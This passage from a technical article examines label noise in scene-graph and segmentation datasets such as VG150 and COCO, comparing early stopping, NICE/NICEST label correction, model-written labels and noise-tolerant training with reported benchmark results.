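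Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Label Wave doesn't work if there is little or no label noise, or if strong safeguards against overfitting keep the network from fitting the errors. The count may then never rise, though there may also be no need to stop early. The user also has to choose k and p. When Baygorrea and Gomes tested Label Wave on MNIST, they tried nine combinations and ranked them, along with other stopping rules, using correct labels that a practitioner wouldn't have. Label Wave was designed for classification, whereas a scene graph model makes many predictions per image, so anyone adapting it would first have to decide what counts as a change.

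Ma and colleagues measured how well a noisy validation set works for choosing an epoch on medical images. For each run they reported three test accuracies: the best of any epoch, that of the epoch with the highest noisy validation score, and the average of the last five epochs. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. PathMNIST contains tissue slides, DRTiD contains photographs of the retina, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

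| Dataset and training labels | Best epoch | Chosen by noisy validation | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, 20% altered at random | 94.4% | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| PathMNIST, 50% altered at random | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| PathMNIST, 50% altered, depending on the image | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| DRTiD, real errors | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| CheXpert, real errors | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

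Choosing an epoch by noisy validation beat the last epochs by 7 to 41 points in the first four rows, and came within about 3 points of the best epoch. Nobody can pick the best epoch in practice, because finding it requires the test labels.

CheXpert is the exception. The epoch with the best noisy validation score was nearly 9 points worse than the best epoch and almost 3 points worse than the final one. Software extracted CheXpert's training labels from radiologists' reports, whereas eight radiologists labelled its test set. The software probably makes the same mistakes on training and validation images, so a model that copied them would get a higher validation score. The classes are also unevenly sized, so Ma and colleagues' result doesn't isolate the cause.

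If one class has trustworthy labels, it can guide the choice of model version. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a classifier that separates real astronomical events from false detections. Some of the survey's "bogus" labels belong to real events, which makes validation accuracy unreliable, so the researchers choose the version that misses the fewest of the events they injected into the data. However, a model could score well by this rule if it called nearly everything real.

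Stopping early may also be the wrong decision. It brought no visible benefit to the larger, deeper networks in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments. They also analysed a simpler type of model mathematically and found that the outcome depends on the balance between two parts, one that learns the shared rule and one that provides room to fit unpredictable labels. If the second part is too small, accuracy on new data peaks before the model has fitted every label, then falls. If it is too large, accuracy keeps improving throughout training but never gets as high as it could. At the boundary between too little and too much, a model that has fitted every wrong label does better than any model of this type stopped earlier. They leave open why deep networks behave similarly, and they studied only random label errors.

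The safest course is to train to the end, save the model after every epoch and choose between the saved versions afterwards. The noisy validation score or the Label Wave count can narrow the choice to two or three. Annotators can then use the relabelling shortcut from step 3 to decide between them, labelling only the images on which those versions disagree. The chosen model's final accuracy should come from a separate set of relabelled images.

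## Does cleaning the labels close the gap?

If wrong labels cause the generalization gap, correcting them should produce a better model, but the size of the gap is a poor way to check this. The invented ten-class model from earlier trained on labels that were 20% wrong. Suppose cleaning cuts that share to 5% and raises the model's true accuracy from 90% to 93%, while the model still fits 98% of the correct training labels and 90% of the wrong ones.

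| Training labels | Validation labels | Training score | Validation score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 96.4% | 72.2% | 24.2 |
| Cleaned | Original | 97.6% | 74.6% | 23.0 |
| Original | All correct | 96.4% | 90.0% | 6.4 |
| Cleaned | All correct | 97.6% | 93.0% | 4.6 |

Cleaning the training labels improved the model, but the gap on the original validation labels barely shrank because a fifth of those labels are still wrong. Correcting only the validation labels cut the gap to 6.4 points without changing the model. A fair test therefore compares a model trained on the original labels with one trained on the cleaned labels, using the same trustworthy held-out labels for both. In the table, this comparison gives a rise from 90% to 93%. The best-documented cleaning experiments on Visual Genome had no such held-out labels.

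### How NICE corrects Visual Genome

NICE is a program that cleans VG150 without any new human labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *The Devil is in the Labels*, and the same group revised it for NICEST. It targets vague words, random choices between synonyms and missing relationships, in three steps:

1. To find missing relationships, the researchers trained the Neural Motifs model only on pairs of objects that have a label, then ran it on every unlabelled pair. Where the model was confident enough, they added its predicted predicate as a new label.
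2. To find doubtful labels, they took one predicate at a time and compared the visual features of all the relationships with that label, including the new ones. For each relationship they counted how many others lay within a set distance. They sorted the relationships into four groups by this count and treated the group with the fewest neighbours as doubtful.
3. To correct a doubtful label, they found the three most similar relationships with the same two object names, such as girl and chair. These neighbours voted on the predicate, and closer ones had more weight. The new label was a mixture of the winning predicate and the original one.

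The first step needs a measure of confidence, but there is no list of genuinely missing relationships to learn it from. So the model learns to report a confidence c between 0 and 1 alongside its predictions. If it gives the recorded predicate a probability of p, training scores it on cp + (1 − c), as if it had looked up part of the answer, and adds a penalty of −λ ln c for looking. With λ = 1 and p = 0.3, full confidence costs −ln 0.3, or 1.20, while a confidence of 0.5 costs 0.43 + 0.69, or 1.12, so admitting doubt pays. With p = 0.9, full confidence costs 0.11 and a confidence of 0.5 costs 0.74. (The real loss also gives rare predicates more weight.)

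The confidence threshold was 95% for common predicates (more than 10,000 training examples) and 60% for rare ones (fewer than 500). Adding only rare predicates gave the best results.

The distance in the second step also varies by predicate. "In" can mean that a plant is inside a vase or that a man is wearing a shirt, so relationships labelled "in" form several clusters. A short distance suits common predicates like "in", and a longer one suits rare predicates with a single meaning.

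In the third step, for example, suppose a doubtful "man on bike" has two neighbours labelled "riding", at distances of 5 and 10, and one labelled "on", at a distance of 8. A neighbour at distance d has weight exp(−d²/200), so "riding" gets 0.88 + 0.61 = 1.49 and "on" gets 0.73. The new label is 67% "riding" and 33% "on". The 2022 version replaced the old label with the top-scoring one, which did more damage when that label was wrong.

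NICE detects unusual labels, which are not always wrong. A correct "riding" label on a photograph of a penny-farthing has few close neighbours, so NICE may flag it. If most annotators wrote "on" for men on bikes, those labels lie close together and the second step will probably accept them. Even if it rejects them, the third step can only suggest words that annotators gave to similar pairs.

### What NICEST adds

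Some of NICE's corrections are mistakes. In one photograph, it changed "boy near pizza" to "boy eating pizza". Li and colleagues also acknowledge that most of its changes replace common predicates with rarer ones, which may then get too much weight.

NICEST trains a third model on the combined output of two others, one trained on the original labels and one on NICE's labels. For each relationship, the model whose output matches the recorded label less closely gets more weight, because the researchers treat a close match as a sign of bias. The recorded label then replaces one or both models' outputs, depending on how common the predicate is. This method doubles the time and memory needed for training, but the finished model needs no extra time or memory to run.

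The table shows how the Neural Motifs model scored on the usual VG150 test set, given the correct boxes and object names.

| Training labels | Mean Recall@100 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.8 | 67.2 |
| Missing relationships added | 25.2 | 64.5 |
| Doubtful labels dropped | 22.0 | 59.2 |
| Doubtful labels corrected | 25.2 | 61.3 |
| NICE, all steps | 32.1 | 58.6 |
| NICEST | 31.6 | 61.0 |

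Adding missing relationships and correcting doubtful labels each raised mean Recall@100 by 7.4 points. Doing both raised it by 14.3 points but lowered ordinary recall by 8.6. For rare predicates, Recall@100 rose from 5.7 to 26.0, while for common ones it fell from 80.5 to 69.6. When the model also had to find and name the objects, mean Recall@100 rose from 6.8 to 12.7 and Recall@100 fell from 36.9 to 32.0.

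General-purpose remedies did much less. A published label-correction method for classification left both scores almost unchanged, at 16.9 and 67.5. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the recorded label to all the other labels, gave 19.2 and 64.1.

### Why recall fell

The test labels could be responsible for the drop on common predicates. If the corrected model has learned to answer "riding" where the test label is "on", it loses a match even though its answer is more precise. Li and colleagues' sample outputs fit this explanation loosely. The corrected model answered "growing on" where the original answered "on", but in those cases the test label was also the precise word.

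Alternatively, the corrected model may predict rare predicates too often. A few extra matches on a rare predicate can noticeably raise mean recall, but they hardly change ordinary recall because they are a negligible share of the roughly 184,000 labelled relationships in the test set. Wrong predictions of a rare predicate don't directly lower either score, because recall doesn't count false predictions.

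Methods that don't correct any labels produce the same trade-off. The adjustment by Knyazev and colleagues described earlier, which divided each predicate's score by its frequency, is one example. BPL-SA, which rebalances the predicates while training on the original labels, brought the Motifs model to a mean Recall@100 of 31.7 and a Recall@100 of 52.5. NICE has about the same mean recall and 6 points more ordinary recall, so correcting labels may achieve something that rebalancing doesn't. But BGNN, a different network that also keeps the original labels, beat NICE on both measures, with a mean Recall@100 of 32.9 and a Recall@100 of 61.3.

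In *A Reverse Causal Framework to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised the Motifs model's mean Recall@100 further, to 41.4, by changing only which relationships it trained on at each step, based on its recent losses. A high mean recall on the original test labels is therefore not evidence that anyone has repaired the training labels. NICE shows a similar trade-off on VG-OOD, the split that makes label frequencies misleading, where mean Recall@100 rose from 11.9 to 28.9 and Recall@100 fell from 58.4 to 51.3.

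Both explanations could be partly true, and a small human labelling study would show how much each contributes. Annotators would see a random sample of test relationships where the original model matched the recorded label and the NICE model didn't. Without knowing which model gave which word, they would mark every predicate that is true and the one that fits best. If they usually prefer the NICE model's answer, the test labels explain the fall in recall. If they often mark it false, as with the boy and the pizza, NICE has over-favoured rare predicates. With 400 such cases, the margin of error is at most 5 points.

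A second sample should cover all the cases where the NICE model answers with a rare predicate, to measure how often those answers are wrong. It would also help to run a rebalanced model with the same mean recall on the same photographs, since any advantage NICE has over that model must come from something other than how often NICE gives each answer.

### Removing uninformative relationships

To make VG150-curated, Neau and colleagues removed part-whole relationships such as "man has head", which are mostly true but uninformative. They kept those that another relationship depended on, as "hand holding cup" depends on "person has hand". They then chose a new list of 150 object names and 50 predicates that link as many objects as possible.

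The new version has 636,175 relationships, compared with 622,705 in VG150, and 41,164 distinct subject-predicate-object combinations, compared with 35,412. An intermediate version, VG150-con, has the better-connected vocabulary but keeps the part-whole relationships.

Neau and colleagues trained and tested models separately on each version. The table shows mean Recall@100 for VCTree-TDE, a model that corrects for predicate frequency when making predictions.

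| Dataset for training and testing | Objects given | Model finds the objects |
|---|---|---|
| VG150 | 28.7 | 11.1 |
| VG150-con | 37.0 | 13.1 |
| VG150-curated | 38.2 | 17.1 |

Averaged over three tasks, the curated version raised this model's mean recall by 39% relative to VG150. But the test sets contain different relationships and predicates, so the columns differ in test set as well as model. When the model is given the objects, most of the gain comes from the new vocabulary, before any part-whole labels are removed. The ranking of models also changed. With the objects given, Motifs-TDE did slightly better than VCTree-TDE on VG150 but worse on VG150-curated.

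They also ran a test that didn't score the model against relationship labels. They retrained sg2im, which generates pictures from scene graphs, and measured how closely its pictures resembled real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better. The distance fell from 115.2 with VG150 to 96.8 with the curated version. This suggests that the curated graphs carry more information about the scene, but it doesn't show that wrong labels harmed the model, since the labels they removed were mostly correct.

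### Labels written by models

Another option is to have a model write the missing labels. Park, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this for *Synthetic Visual Genome*, which has 5.6 million relationships on 146,000 images. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4V invented relationships when it wrote a scene graph from scratch. So they started with 33,000 COCO photographs that already had detailed human labels and asked GPT-4V only to fill in relationships between chosen objects. Simple rules then removed impossible spatial relationships, and a question-answering model filtered the rest.

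ROBIN, a smaller model trained on these graphs, then labelled another 113,000 images. GPT-4o edited the results by deleting unlikely relationships and adding others. The resulting graphs have 2.4 relationships per labelled region, compared with 0.6 in Visual Genome.

Park and colleagues trained ROBIN further, once on its own unedited graphs and once on the graphs after GPT-4o had edited them, and scored both models on separate benchmarks about relationships. Training on the unedited graphs raised the average score by only 0.5 points and lowered two scores, Visual Spatial Reasoning by 0.9 and What's Up by 1.0. Training on the edited graphs raised every score, by 2.2 points on average. Because the benchmarks don't take their answers from ROBIN's graphs, this is better evidence that wrong labels do harm than a higher score on VG150 would be. But GPT-4o added relationships as well as deleting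 them, so part of the gain may come from more complete labels.

Park and colleagues also asked a language model questions about photographs, giving it scene graphs instead of the images. It answered more accurately with Visual Genome's graphs after GPT-4 had edited them, and more accurately still when the graphs also included ROBIN's relationships.

Model-written labels also contain errors. *Towards Spatio-Temporal World Scene Graph Generation from Monocular Videos* (2026) lists invented content, ambiguous scenes and descriptions attached to the wrong object. For that paper, trained annotators checked every relationship the model proposed. Starting from the model's answers saved time, but the audit experiments showed that people tend to accept a label they are shown.

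Such checking may bring only a modest gain. *Multi-Modal Scene Graph with Kolmogorov-Arnold Experts for Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes a system that learns from model-written scene graphs to answer questions about videos, mostly of musical instruments. Correcting the graphs with rules, a language model and experts who checked a sample raised accuracy from 61.5% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose 2.2 points on questions about what is visible but did not improve on questions about sound.

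Checking every label also becomes impractical at larger scales. *Synthetic Visual Genome 2* (2026) covers more than 636,000 videos. A model that labels a whole dataset probably repeats the same kind of mistake, much like annotators who share a labelling habit. If it also labels the validation set, the validation score will not reveal the mistake.

### Repairing outlines in COCO

Kimhi and colleagues checked whether their repairs improved COCO's labels by comparing them with the more careful LVIS outlines. Their software trains a model on the original labels, then examines the model's predictions just inside and just outside each outline. If the model predicts the object on both sides, the outline probably cuts into the object, so the software moves the outline outwards. If the model predicts background on both sides, the software moves the outline inwards. If it predicts the object inside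 and background outside, the outline stays.

They compared this with a cruder method that replaces the outline with the model's. Each method could edit 30% of the outlines. They then trained a standard network on the repaired labels and scored it on reference labels. Boundary AP is AP with matches counted by Boundary IoU, which makes it stricter about edges.

| Training labels | Edits that helped | Edits that harmed | AP | Boundary AP |
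|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's human outlines | | | 30.45 | 17.05 |
| After replacement | 50.7% | 44.8% | 30.31 | 16.61 |
| After local repair | 51.4% | 38.6% | 30.52 | 16.81 |
| Artificially damaged outlines | | | 26.70 | 14.34 |
| After replacement | 74.6% | 24.1% | 27.17 | 14.42 |
| After local repair | 83.3% | 12.8% | 27.52 | 15.11 |

Local repair made six or seven good edits for every harmful one on artificially damaged labels, and both AP and Boundary AP rose. On human outlines, it made about four good edits for every three harmful ones. AP rose by 0.07, much less than the standard deviation of 0.26 between repeated training runs, and Boundary AP fell. Average Boundary IoU with the LVIS outlines improved only from 70.8% to 71.5%.

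Even much better repairs might have improved the model only slightly, because the annotators' errors in these outlines seem to have reduced its accuracy very little. In the earlier comparison, training on the reference labels themselves, about half of which were still COCO's own, raised this network's AP by only 0.44.

How well the software repairs labels also depends on the kind of error. In the cases Kimhi and colleagues examined, it fixed 92% of outlines that cut into an object and 88% of those that spilled over its edge. It fixed only 25% of outlines with a large part missing, 20% of those around very thin objects and 14% of those that merged two neighbouring objects of the same class.

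### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

A training method can give suspicious labels less influence instead of correcting them. Divide-Mix works this way, and on CIFAR-10N it nearly closed the gap between training on human labels and training on correct ones. Kimhi and colleagues adapted it to the class labels in COCO and tested it on six sets of noisy labels, which were human, artificial or model-written. It lowered AP on all six, and on COCO's human labels AP fell from 30.45 to 27.06.

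Divide-Mix treats high-loss labels as suspect, but each object in COCO has two labels, a class and an outline, and either can be wrong separately. Class loss identified artificial class errors very well. Loss over the whole outline hardly separated good outlines from bad ones, because most of an outline's area is right even when its edge is not. Measuring the loss only along the edge worked better, but correct edges can also have a high loss if the photograph is blurred. A method that ignores an object because its class looks doubtful may also lose a useful outline.

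The researchers' method assesses the class and the edge separately. Over three training runs on human labels, a simple version averaged 30.85, compared with 30.19 for ordinary training. The full version, which also uses the predictions on both sides of the outline, averaged 30.54. On artificially damaged labels, the full version scored higher than the simple one, 28.57 against 28.12. The method that scores best on artificial errors may therefore be the wrong choice for human labels.

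### Choosing what to clean

The validation set should come first, because nobody can judge the other options without corrected validation labels. Correcting them also takes less than a tenth of the work of correcting the training labels, since VG150 has 5,000 validation images and between about 57,700 and 68,500 training images, depending on how researchers count them. A team that can't relabel all 5,000 can relabel only the images on which two candidate models disagree, as long as it is comparing the models' accuracy. It should also keep the original validation labels, since published scores use them.

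Relabelling the training set by hand makes sense if the relabelled samples show that the model has memorized many wrong labels, or that annotators share a habit the team can't accept. Written rules can end such a habit, whereas NICE can only reuse words the annotators already used. Before relabelling the whole set, a team can relabel a random tenth of the training images, train one model on the old labels and another on the new ones, and score both on the reference labels. Random errors usually do more harm in a small training set, which has fewer correct labels to offset them, so if the new labels don't improve the score on a tenth of the images, they are unlikely to improve it on the full set.

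Automatic correction takes little effort, but someone should check a random sample of its edits against the photographs. At the rates Kimhi and colleagues found on human outlines, 400 edits would include about 206 improvements and 154 harmful changes. The difference of about 51 has a margin of error of 37, so a much smaller sample could not show whether the edits helped overall.

Reweighting makes sense when the gap comes mainly from rare predicates, and it needs no new labels, but it also magnifies any errors in those predicates' labels. VG150 has 31 times as many "on" labels as "riding" labels, so if each label's weight is inversely proportional to its predicate's frequency, one wrong "riding" label counts as much as 31 wrong "on" labels. A team that reweights should check the rare labels first, which won't take long because there are few of them, and report both recall and mean recall.

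Leaving the training labels alone is reasonable if the noise rate is low, if most of the gap comes from correctly labelled images, or if better labels help as little in a trial as the COCO outlines did. The annotation budget would then be better spent on new photographs of the relationships the model gets wrong.
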